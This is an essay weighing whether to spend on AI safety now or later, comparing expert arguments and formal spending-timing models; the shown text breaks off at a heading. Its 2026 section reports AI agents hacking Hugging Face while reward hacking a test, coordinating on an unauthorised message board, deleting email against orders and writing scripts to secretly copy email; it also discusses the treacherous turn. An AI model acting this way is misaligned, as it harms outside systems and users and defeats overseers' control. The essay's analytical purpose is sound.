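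Experts may not recognise the signs that AGI is close, either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one three years later. Yudkowsky's explanation is that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. Most experts also know less than the people on the leading project, so they will recognise the signs even later.

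Yudkowsky asked a conference panel, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that if they couldn't say what was impossible in two years, they had no basis for confidence about decades. This is a good reply to anyone as confident as Bouchard, but it doesn't count against someone like Tom, who already spreads his probability over a wide range of dates.

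The historical examples show that experts sometimes miss something that is very close, but not how often they do. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive suddenly or through visible, steady progress. Yudkowsky chose two famous surprises, and Hanson could answer with locomotives, which improved steadily for a century. Byrnes, who agrees with Yudkowsky here, gives one example of each kind. A proof of the Poincaré conjecture in mathematics appeared suddenly in 2002 after about a century, whereas the Linux operating system went from nearly useless to extremely useful in full public view.

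Hanson's argument also doesn't depend on everyone agreeing that AGI is near. If AI problems start small, as he expects, a company can fix the problems it already has without having a view on AGI. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger against the other kind of waiting, in which a donor or a government withholds funding until the danger is clear.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", warning signs that should appear before AGI does. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that this works only if there is ample time between the signs appearing and AGI arriving. If the remaining safety work takes twenty years, a sign that gives five years' notice is nearly useless, though it would be very useful if the work took only three.

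Waiting can also become a habit. In the early days of his research institute, Yudkowsky found that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He suggests that anyone who wants to work on the problem later should spend a couple of hours every six months designing the best solution they can, then publish it. Tom could do something similar with his budget by writing down now which results would make him spend ten times as much, so that he can't quietly change his mind when they arrive. This takes almost no effort, so a skeptic who means to spend more when the evidence changes has no reason to refuse.

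### What early research achieved

Alexander's essay describes what people in 2015 thought AI safety research could achieve. Surveys at the time put human-level AI about 25 years away. His readers raised an objection much like Bouchard's. If the computing pioneer Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, they said, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

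Alexander replied that researchers in 2015 were trying to identify problems that would affect many possible kinds of AI, so that they would understand those problems by the time the engineering began. Nobody was trying to write a conscience for an AI that engineers would build in 2075. He gave three examples of such problems. An AI that learns from rewards might find a way to seize the reward without doing the task, as some people with electrodes in their brains press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour. An AI that makes decisions by formal mathematics might fall for the promise of an enormous reward. And an AI might follow an order literally, like a robot that is told to bring peace and does so by destroying all life.

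He also doubted that people could put off working on these problems until they saw them. AI might go from human level to far beyond it in days or months. Tests of weaker systems would also be misleading if there were a treacherous turn, in which an AI cheats only once it is capable enough to get away with it. Hanson thinks a sudden jump is unlikely, but a treacherous turn could happen even if progress is gradual, and then small failures wouldn't provide the warning Hanson expects.

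Of the three predictions, the worry about rewards has held up very well. Developers now call this problem reward hacking, and it is common in training AI systems. The worry about literal orders has held up less well, since today's language models can usually work out what people mean. The worry about enormous promised rewards has had little practical importance so far.

But most of the solutions that laboratories use today came later than the work that named the problems, or from somewhere else. The best-known is learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI's answers and developers train it to produce the kind that people prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI later used the method to train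 the models behind ChatGPT, which came out in 2022, about five years after the paper.

The method drew on older, ordinary AI research. In 2000, Ng and Russell published a paper on how a machine could infer someone's goals from their behaviour. In 2009, Brad Knox and Peter Stone had people train a Tetris-playing program by telling it when it was doing well. These researchers could study how machines learn what people want without knowing how AGI would be built, and their work turned out to matter for systems that didn't exist yet.

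Interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a trained AI system, supports Hanson's side. Researchers need a network to study, and the networks that matter today didn't exist in 2010. Spending heavily on the field in 2000 would probably have achieved very little. Laboratories now use interpretability in some of their checks on new models.

Laboratories make the least use of the most abstract early research. Much of the work before 2015 was about how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, or how an AI could trust an improved version of itself. No leading laboratory is known to train or test its models with the results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, did much of this work and has since moved mostly to policy and public communication. The research could still prove useful if AGI is very different from today's systems, but so far it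 looks like an example of nearsightedness.

The work that people now build on most began to appear when researchers connected these worries to actual machine learning. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the effort as shifting toward a technical agenda in 2014 and becoming more mainstream in 2015, and calls the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a landmark. That paper described reward hacking and several other problems in a way that let ordinary AI researchers study them in their own systems. This was only a few years after deep learning had begun to dominate the field, which is about when work should start under Hanson's rule.

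A dollar invested in 2015 at 5% a year would be worth about $1.70 today, so for spending it on AI safety in 2015 to have been the better choice, each dollar of work done then had to be only 1.7 times as valuable as a dollar of work done now. Very little was being spent at the time. Alexander complained that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much for one fight as people had spent on AI risk in all of history. He had heard people in the field say that a $10 million donation from Elon Musk meant money was no longer their main problem. That donation equals about 0.5% of the grants that funders expect to make in 2026.

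The early spending plausibly cleared such a low hurdle, mainly because it brought people into the field, which is the kind of benefit Ord predicted. Christiano had been writing about AI safety for years before the 2017 paper, and some of today's safety teams grew out of the same small community.

The strongest doubt is whether the useful work would have happened anyway. AI companies badly wanted models that follow instructions, so somebody would probably have developed learning from human feedback even if nobody had worried about AGI. The method also helped make chatbots popular, which brought more money into building AI. If the resulting faster progress leaves less time for safety work, some of the benefit is lost.

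The record also supports starting early more than it supports spending heavily early. Alexander was more than 95% confident that people would eventually build AI so powerful that their survival would depend on its goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible and that people should start then. He didn't think civilisation should put all its resources into the problem, and he thought the main shortage was clever people willing to work on it.

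### How far premise 3 survives 2026

Bouchard published her essay in May 2026. Over the following months, it became much harder to say that researchers have nothing concrete to study.

The most serious case began while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could solve difficult cybersecurity problems. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI later said that the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

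METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes a hack that lasted several days and that AI agents coordinated on a message board nobody had authorised. About 700 agents took part. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) explains that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but together they could do things that none of them could have done alone.

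The hack's apparent cause is close to what Alexander worried about in 2015. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays Fortune's reporting, links the hack to reward hacking. Knox, who had worked on the Tetris program, examined the test's scoring with two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve a problem got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this probably contributed to the hack. In a separate experiment, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for taking known shortcuts. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its task to get the answers.

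These agents were being tested, as were many of the others that made the news. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists Anthropic and Google models that got into other organisations' systems because somebody had set up a test environment badly. But agents have also exceeded their authority in ordinary use. In February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw look through her email and told it not to act without her approval. It started deleting messages and kept going when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that her original instruction had apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory because her inbox was so large. It also describes a paper from October in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs.

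This is enough to refute premise 3 as a claim about today's systems. Hanson told AI Impacts that it is always a good time to work on concrete problems that people already have, and these are concrete problems. Researchers can reproduce them, change the scoring or the training, and see whether the agents behave better. They can also discover that a safety measure has backfired. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training the model to resist malicious instructions, a possible side effect that nobody would have discovered from an abstract theory of AGI.

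A skeptic can reasonably answer that these are ordinary failures of computer security. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, says that an agent tries to complete its task and doesn't reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted. Better monitoring and narrower permissions would prevent a lot of the damage. Companies have good reasons to pay for those themselves, so donors may not need to.

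On this view, 2026 went roughly as Hanson would expect. Systems failed, people noticed, and they responded before anything catastrophic happened. OpenAI cancelled the release of one model and suspended training of its most advanced systems. That is some evidence against Yudkowsky, since at least one company stopped without waiting for proof that AGI was near. But people still disagree about how dangerous these events were. Russell described them to an Indian audience as a significant loss of control, while Cragg's account makes them sound like an IT problem.

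Byrnes's story fits the year so far about as well as Hanson's, because both predict small accidents followed by attempts to fix them. They differ about what happens next. If agents become more capable over the next few years and serious incidents become rarer, Hanson will look right. If every fix fails once the next generation of models arrives, waiting for problems to appear will look much more dangerous. Counting news reports won't show which is right, because companies are also using more agents and looking harder for misbehaviour.

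The skeptic can also answer that today's agents may not resemble AGI. Bouchard points out that AI researchers don't agree on which technology will lead to it. If it comes from an idea nobody has had yet, better ways of training today's language models could be as irrelevant to AGI as a safer steam engine was to the nuclear bomb. The 2026 incidents can't refute this, because they are evidence only about existing systems. Reward hacking would carry over to any AGI that learns from rewards, as Alexander argued, but today's fixes for it might not work on that AGI.

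How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 25% chance that today's safety methods would still apply to an AGI built in 2076. At 3% growth, the 50-year hurdle is 4.4. Work on those methods now clears it only if, when they do apply, the work is about 18 times (4.4 ÷ 0.25) as valuable as the same work done in 2076. That is hard to achieve, so premise 3 remains a strong reason not to spend heavily on today's systems for the sake of an AGI that far away.

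If AGI is built by 2036, engineers will have very little time to replace today's methods, so Tom might give a 90% chance that the safety work carries over. The ten-year hurdle is only 1.3, and dividing it by 90% gives about 1.5. Bouchard's people in the 1890s had no idea how the bomb would work, but it was also fifty years away. If AGI turns out to be only ten years away, Tom probably already knows roughly how it will work.

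## Models of how spending should be spread over time

A funder has to set this year's budget without knowing whether AGI will arrive in ten years or fifty. Three published models address this problem. One compares work that prepares for an early AGI with work that prepares for a late one. The other two calculate how quickly an AI safety fund should spend its money.

### Preparing for early or late AGI

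Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asks whether an extra unit of safety work should prepare for AGI arriving within 20 years or in 20 to 70 years. He leaves out arrival after more than 70 years because today's work would then probably matter less. Preparing for the early case might mean solving a specific technical problem, based on guesses about what kind of AI people will build. Preparing for the later case might mean encouraging people to start careers in AI safety, which could take decades to produce results.

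On a long timeline, AGI is more likely to arrive late than early. But a late arrival also gives people much longer to work on safety, so one more unit of work makes less difference. How much less depends on how quickly returns diminish.

Cotton-Barratt starts from uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Suppose making AGI safe will take 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, 10,000 to 100,000, or 100,000 to 1 million, with each range equally likely. Then 10,000 researcher-years give a one in three chance of success, 100,000 give two in three, and 1 million make success certain. Each tenfold increase in total work adds one in three to the chance of success, so the chance rises with the logarithm of the total. If the total is *r* researcher-years, one more researcher-year adds a chance proportional to 1/*r*.

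The value of an extra unit of work also depends on *p*, the chance that we face that case at all, and on *n*, how relevant work done today will be when AGI arrives. This makes its value proportional to *p* × *n* ÷ *r*. Dividing the early case by the later one gives:

early value ÷ later value = (early *p* ÷ later *p*) × (early *n* ÷ later *n*) × (later *r* ÷ early *r*)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would get ten times as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 by 10 gives 3.3, so work on the early case is about three times as valuable as work on the later one.

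Even slow growth in spending is enough to produce the factor of ten. If yearly spending on AI safety grows 4% a year, people will spend ten times as much in total before AGI if it arrives in 45 years rather than in ten.

This calculation assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tries the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until AGI arrives. If you raise the total by 1% today, it will still be 1% higher in 2076. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same chance of success whatever the total is, so the value of a unit of work now depends on how much work people have already done, not on how long they have left. A unit is worth more when the total is small because it raises the total by a bigger percentage. His colleagues' median estimate was that people had done three times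 as much work on the later case as on the earlier one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

He expects the truth to lie between the two versions. The growth version is probably too favorable to the later case, because no field grows exponentially for 70 years.

With the median estimates of relevance and total work, the direct version favours early-case work unless the later case is more than 15 times as likely as the early one (1.5 × 10 = 15). The table applies both versions to timelines with a median of 45 years.

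| Shape of the timeline | Early chance ÷ later chance | Early value ÷ later value, direct | Early value ÷ later value, with growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 0.67 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Lognormal, spread 0.8 | 0.28 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Lognormal, spread 0.5 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 years | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Someone with the 0.8 curve should aim technical research at early AGI, where it is about four times as valuable, and can aim recruitment at either early or later AGI. Someone with the 0.5 curve, who gives AGI only about a 0.1% chance of arriving within ten years, can aim research at either case but should aim recruitment at later AGI. A person can therefore expect AGI to be decades away and still have a good reason to spend most of today's research money on the possibility that it comes early.

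These ratios apply to the next unit of work. If funders move money to the early case, its advantage shrinks. A ratio of 3.3 falls to 1 once total spending on the early case has grown by a factor of 3.3 relative to spending on the later one.

### How far to trust the ratio

Taking the colleagues' lowest estimate of each ratio makes early-case work about an eighth as valuable as later-case work, and taking their highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. But he thinks the estimates support the claim that neither kind of work is thousands of times better than the other, so an unusually good project of either kind probably beats a typical project of the other.

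The result depends most on the assumption of logarithmic returns, which he admits does "quite a bit of work". Under that assumption, ten times as much total work makes the next unit ten times less valuable. If it made the next unit only about 3.2 times less valuable, the direct ratio would fall to 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, and early-case work would lose its advantage. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for a problem of completely unknown difficulty, but a worse one for Byrnes's scenario, in which researchers can already list several specific things to work out.

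The estimates are also eleven years old. In 2015 hardly anyone was preparing for AGI within 20 years, whereas much of today's effort goes into systems companies expect to build soon. If people have now done equal amounts of work on both cases, the growth version favours the later case by about 3.6 to 1 on the 0.8 curve. However, Tom's guesses about whether today's methods will still apply (90% for an AGI built by 2036, 25% for one built in 2076) favour the earlier case more strongly, with a relevance ratio of 3.6 instead of 1.5.

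Preparing for a very early AGI may also be futile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations it recommends might not be ready in time. The logarithmic formula gives work the most value when there is the least time to do it, which can't be right for a ten-year project if AGI is three years away. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes the more general idea that people can do more about an early AGI than a late one.

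Some researchers already choose work suited to AGI arriving early, for a reason close to Cotton-Barratt's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the date of AGI as uncertain and argues that developers need safety measures they could use at any time. It therefore covers measures that fit into current AI development and leaves out more foundational research.

Cotton-Barratt suspects that without a deliberate correction, people will do too little of this work. If AGI has a 1% chance of coming soon, it almost certainly won't, and afterwards it will look as though there was never any chance. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on a project that will probably seem silly in hindsight. This argument was more convincing in 2015 than it is now, when worrying about early AGI is fashionable.

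The model measures every option by how much it reduces existential risk, so Tom can use it to rank one kind of safety work against another. He can't use it to decide how much to spend, however carefully he chooses his estimates, because it doesn't compare safety work with alternatives such as malaria nets or a tax cut.

### A fund that waits

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) treats all the donors to AI safety as a single fund. Every ten years, the fund chooses how much to spend on research and invests the rest. The date AGI arrives and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both uncertain, and both follow lognormal distributions. If the fund has paid for enough research when AGI arrives, everyone survives and the fund gets a benefit equal to the logarithm of its remaining money; otherwise, everyone dies and the benefit is zero. The best plan is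 the one with the highest expected benefit.

If the median date for AGI is near 2050, which was about 30 years away when Dickens wrote, the fund should spend nothing in any decade when AGI is very unlikely. It should spend about 3% of its money a year once the median date is within a few decades, and less again if that date passes without AGI. If the median date is ten years away, the fund should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% a year after that. If it is 100 years away, the fund should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

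Investment returns are the main reason for the wait. On a lognormal timeline with a median of 100 years and a spread of 0.8, the chance of AGI within ten years is about 0.2%. A fund that invests at 5% for those ten years can then buy 63% more research, unless AGI arrives first.

The curve for how much research is necessary adds another reason to wait. Suppose the median requirement is $10 billion, with a spread of 1. A fund that spends $1 billion has a 1% chance of having spent enough, and a fund that spends $5 billion has a 24% chance. Spending five times as much raises the chance more than twentyfold, so a small fund does better to grow first. This curve is very different from Cotton-Barratt's, on which the first dollars are the most valuable. It also leaves out Hanson's small group watching for trouble, whose work would be useful long before the whole problem was solved.

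Waiting is safe in this model because it assumes money can buy any amount of research instantly. Dickens acknowledges that this isn't true, and for Tom it is the most damaging assumption. If some of the research has a long lead time, the fund may start too late. On the 100-year timeline with a spread of 0.8, AGI has about a 19% chance of arriving during the 50 years in which the fund spends nothing.

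A reader objected to a different assumption, that the fund's goals include having money left after AGI. If friendly AGI could protect people from every later danger, leftover money would hardly matter compared with surviving. Dickens replied that an earlier version of the model only minimised the chance of extinction. In that version the fund still spent faster when timelines were shorter, but it spent a much larger share each decade, and sometimes everything. So the 3% and 5% depend partly on how much he values leftover money.

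People still disagree about whether that money would be useful. A comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026) quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's attack on the philosopher William MacAskill, who favours saving some philanthropic money for a period of explosive AI progress. Mowshowitz grants that the investments might do very well, but he thinks the savings will do little good by then, because people will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding. His argument seems mostly right against saving for after AGI, but it is weaker against Tom's plan to save for the 2050s and spend the money before AGI arrives.

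Dickens also applied the model to people's time instead of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that recruiting and training made its workforce grow 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to only recruit and train until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. He wasn't sure he had set this up correctly, and the result is hard to accept because it leaves an even chance that AGI arrives before anyone has done any direct research.

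### A fund that spends every year

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also model a single fund, but it tries only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. It can spend money on research, meaning knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models, or on influence over the people who build AGI, through personal connections or policy. Three quantities change over time:

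- money grows with investment returns and new donations, and falls by whatever the fund spends;
- research grows each year by (research spending)^0.3, and 3% of the existing stock goes out of date;
- influence grows each year by *c* × (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3, and the existing stock decays so fast that half is gone in 2.8 years.

The factor *c* falls as more people compete for influence. Cook and Corlouer guess that by 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence as it had in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

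In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and a large amount of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first as preparedness grows, then quickly, then slowly again. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it would go well, applies a 2% yearly discount for other disasters, and adds up the results.

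In the model, the fund has $4 billion in 2022, which grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. In the intermediate case, the median arrival date for AGI is 2040, and AGI would have had a 10% chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022. In this case, the fund should spend about 12% of its money a year until 2030, split roughly evenly between research and influence.

The table gives the yearly rate until 2030 for each of their nine cases. The gain in brackets is how much better the best plan does than spending 4% a year, which is slightly more than they thought funders were spending at the time.

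| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 38%) | 18% (gain 18%) | 15% (gain 12%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39%) | 12% (gain 15%) | 10% (gain 12%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12%) | 8% (gain 6%) | 5% (gain 2%) |

These figures are rough, because elsewhere Cook and Corlouer give a rate of 6.5% for the hard case with a 2050 median and a gain of about 30% for the intermediate case. With their standard inputs, the best plan gives about a 32% chance of success after discounting, so a 15% relative gain adds about four percentage points.

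Unlike Dickens's fund, this one never delays spending, because the first dollars spent each year are by far the most productive. Spending $100 million a year for ten years produces about five times as much research as spending $1 billion in a single year. Investment returns can't make up for that. At 8.5% a year, money more than doubles in ten years, but doubling a year's budget buys only 23% more research that year. Tom should prefer this model if he thinks a sudden, large increase in funding in the 2060s would mostly be wasted, and Dickens's if he thinks the field could absorb it.

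When Cook and Corlouer varied nearly all their inputs at random instead of using best guesses, the best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the fund could change its rate once, in 2030, it did best by spending about 8% a year before then and about 6% afterwards. They ran only a small number of simulations, so these results are less reliable than they may seem.

### Their longest timelines

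Cook and Corlouer's latest median date for AGI, 2050, was only 28 years away when they wrote, so none of their cases quite reaches a long timeline, but the trend is still informative. The later AGI arrives, the less the fund should spend each year and the less it gains from getting the timing right. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the best plan is less than 2% better than spending 4% a year. Someone who thinks AGI is distant and very hard to make safe therefore has little reason to worry about this year's spending rate, at least within the model.

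Tom would lose more than anyone under their assumptions about decay. After 50 years, 22% of today's research would still be useful, and essentially none of today's influence would be left. If AGI arrives in 2076, a lobbying campaign in 2027 would achieve nothing unless it produced something that lasts, such as a law. Even the 22% may be too high. They guess that between 1% and 30% of research on language models like those of 2022 would still be useful for an AGI built in 2050, and the 3% decay rate fits the top of that range. At the bottom of the range, about 0.25% would still be useful after 50 years.

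Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model, especially for people with long timelines, is that it leaves out research the fund doesn't pay for. If outsiders do a lot of this research, the timing of the fund's spending hardly matters. The omission was easier to ignore in 2022. If Anthropic's safety computing alone is worth roughly $0.7 billion a year, outsiders now do a large part of the work, and over 50 years universities and governments could do most of it.

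They also built a second version, which separates things that grow, such as skills and trust, from work that soon goes out of date, such as applying safety ideas to current AI systems. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the fund should at first spend no more than about 3% of its resources a year on work that soon goes out of date. But their lognormal curve makes AGI very unlikely in the first few years, and they say that a curve giving those years more weight would mean spending more at the start.

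### What critics found

The fund's growth rate was the first assumption to look wrong. Cook and Corlouer based it on the growth of money associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. That money included Sam Bankman-Fried's estimated $17 billion, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. They estimated growth of 21% a year since 2015, but without his fortune it was about 6%. When they tested lower growth rates, the best plan was to spend more slowly, though still faster than funders were spending. A donor could also conclude from FTX's collapse that it is better to spend sooner, because money saved for later may disappear.

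One reviewer thought the general approach was right for somebody who controls the whole AI safety budget, but thought the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. In the most serious one the reviewer described, the value of money the fund holds back until a warning that AGI is close depended on whether the model counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. The percentages in the table assume there is no such warning, so this error doesn't affect them. But it casts doubt on another result, that being able to spend 20% of the money in a final year of warning would raise the chance of success by 56%. Tom very much wants to know whether that figure is right, because he is saving for a late warning.

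The same reviewer pointed out that if a donor controls only part of the money, his best spending rate depends on how fast other funders spend. If Tom saves, they might spend more to fill the gap, or they might save too and leave nobody paying for the work.

Other readers doubted that the fund could find enough good projects. The model assumes an endless supply of them, each a little worse than the last, but funders might run out. Spending a third of an endowment every year might also give the field a reputation for waste. Cook and Corlouer agree that a shortage of people to vet projects limits spending, though they take this as a sign that the good projects funders find are very valuable.

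The most basic problem is that nearly all of the model's roughly 40 inputs are guesses. According to the appendix, each got at least five minutes' thought, and sometimes no more. One consequence is that money is extremely effective in the model. A 10% larger endowment raises the chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%, at least twenty times the effect implied by Jones's minimum guess.

### Why the percentages don't give a budget

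| Model | Objective | Main inputs | Result | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | Find the most valuable use of one more unit of safety work | Chance of each case, relevance of today's work, total work on each | Direct work for early AGI is 3.3 times as valuable; work that attracts more work is 1.5 times as valuable for late AGI | Returns are logarithmic |
| Dickens | Maximise the expected value of what remains after AGI | Date of AGI, research needed, investment return | Peak of 3% a year for a 2050 median; 5% for ten years away; nothing for 50 years if 100 years away | Money becomes research instantly |
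| Cook and Corlouer | Maximise the chance that AGI goes well | About 40, including growth, decay and competition | About 12% a year in the intermediate case; 5% to 35% across cases | Only the fund pays for research |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of money that donors have already set aside for AI safety, so they can't be compared with Jones's percentages, which are shares of GDP. Twelve percent of $4 billion is $480 million, or less than 0.002% of US GDP. Jones's 1% of GDP is $290 billion, more than 70 times the $4 billion fund.

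These models address how fast to spend a fund, whereas Tom and Mara disagree at least partly about how big the fund should be. A skeptic and an advocate could agree to spend 5% a year. At that rate, a $60 million fund spends $3 million a year, about what Bouchard would start with, and a $200 billion fund spends the $10 billion that advocates hope for.

The fund has also grown since 2022. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets that donors could put toward a broad range of causes. If 15% of that goes to AI safety, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed, the fund is now about $55 billion. Spending 5% of it a year would come to $2.8 billion, about 1.5 times the grants funders expect to make in 2026, and spending 12% would come to $6.7 billion. Cook and Corlouer's model gives higher spending rates for richer funds, so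 even these amounts may be too low by its standards.

Cook has since given another reason to spend faster. He guesses that money probably won't be useful after superintelligence, so it makes sense to give more aggressively beforehand.

### Newer models of the final months

The newest models cover months instead of decades. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a laboratory whose AI has just become able to do all its software engineering. At full speed, the laboratory needs another 18 months to build AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. It divides its computing power among serving customers, researching safety and making its AI more capable. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes his figures from the AI Futures Project. They are judgments rather than measurements, and include a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI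 if nobody slows down.

Gan asks when the laboratory should stop making its AI more capable for 12 months and give the spare computing power to safety research. If safety research is equally productive throughout and none of it goes out of date, the laboratory should stop immediately, which cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The answer is the same if stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless instead, the best time to stop is two months in, but the benefit of waiting is negligible. A long wait, until about month nine, is worthwhile only if both of these effects occur, and even then it only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

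Tom expects both to be true over the next 50 years, and to a greater degree, which somewhat supports leaving most research on late AGI until later. But Gan's model excludes the possibility that AGI arrives unexpectedly while the laboratory waits, which is Tom's main reason for spending anything now.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that when a laboratory takes computing power from its customers for safety, it should take more of it early on. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. In older economic models of growth and existential risk, societies instead shift resources toward safety as they get richer. Gan explains that his model differs partly because a lost service counts the same at any date and the danger ends after the 18 months. Over 50 years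 people would get much richer, so the older models probably fit Tom's situation better.

Gan's figures also give a rough estimate of how much early research might help if its results last. To keep the risk below about 5% a month all the way to the end, the laboratory has to cut the danger from its final AI by a factor of 57. If it puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. Gan assumes the laboratory starts with no safety knowledge. If research from decades earlier had already halved the danger, the laboratory would save 2.9 months, about a quarter of the year a rival would need to catch up.

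## Comparison with nuclear and biological weapons

The skeptic's fifth premise is that money does more good against dangers that already exist. The strongest examples are nuclear and biological weapons, which could also kill billions of people. A nuclear war could start today, whereas nobody can lose control of an AGI that doesn't exist yet. If Tom has $1 billion and expects AGI in 50 years, he could reasonably want to spend the money on reducing a danger he already faces.

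### Yearly dangers and one-time dangers

Nuclear war is a state risk, a danger that recurs every year for as long as some condition lasts, in this case that countries keep large arsenals. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Over 45 years, the chance of at least one such war is 1 − 0.999^45, or about 4.4%. If a treaty would permanently halve the annual risk, each year of delay in signing it would add 0.05 percentage points of risk that signing later could not undo.

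AGI is closer to a transition risk, which people face once, when a change occurs. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive in 45 years and brings a 5% risk of catastrophe. That is slightly more than the 4.4% from nuclear war, but delaying the safety work doesn't add to the risk as long as people finish it before AGI arrives. If the work takes five years, they can start in year 40. So a skeptic can accept that AI is the larger danger and still want to fund nuclear safety first.

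This is the best argument for premise 5, but it assumes that Tom knows when AGI will arrive and how long the work will take. On the constant-chance timeline with a 45-year median, Tom's 5% conditional risk means a yearly risk of about 0.08%, nearly as high as the 0.1% for nuclear war. A transition risk that could come at any time is almost as urgent as a state risk of the same size.

The table shows how many percentage points of risk a ten-year delay adds if the work would halve each danger. The AGI rows use the three timelines with a 45-year median.

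| Danger | Work takes effect at once | Work takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, 0.1% a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AGI, constant yearly chance | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| AGI, lognormal, spread 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| AGI, normal, standard deviation 10 years | 0.0006 | 0.15 |

Under the lognormal curve, a ten-year delay to work that takes effect at once is more than six times as harmful for nuclear war as for AGI. If the work takes 20 years, the delay is only about 1.3 times as harmful. It would move the completion of that work from year 20 to year 30, and AGI is five times as likely to arrive in that period as in the next ten years. The skeptic therefore has a good reason to delay quick fixes for AGI, but a much weaker reason to delay slow research.

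The nuclear row also depends on the assumption that a halved risk stays halved, although nuclear safety work can go out of date, just as AI safety work can. One measure Shulman and Thornley list is restarting the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in 2019. If a treaty lasts only ten years, it prevents about as much risk in the 2040s as it would in the 2030s, so delaying it does much less harm.

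The nuclear danger may also change from year to year. Shulman and Thornley mention the possibility that most of it comes from future technology that makes a country doubt it could retaliate, which would tempt it to strike first. In that case nuclear war is partly a transition risk too. The risk from engineered pandemics probably rises over time, because more people will be able to make a dangerous pathogen.

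### How large each danger is

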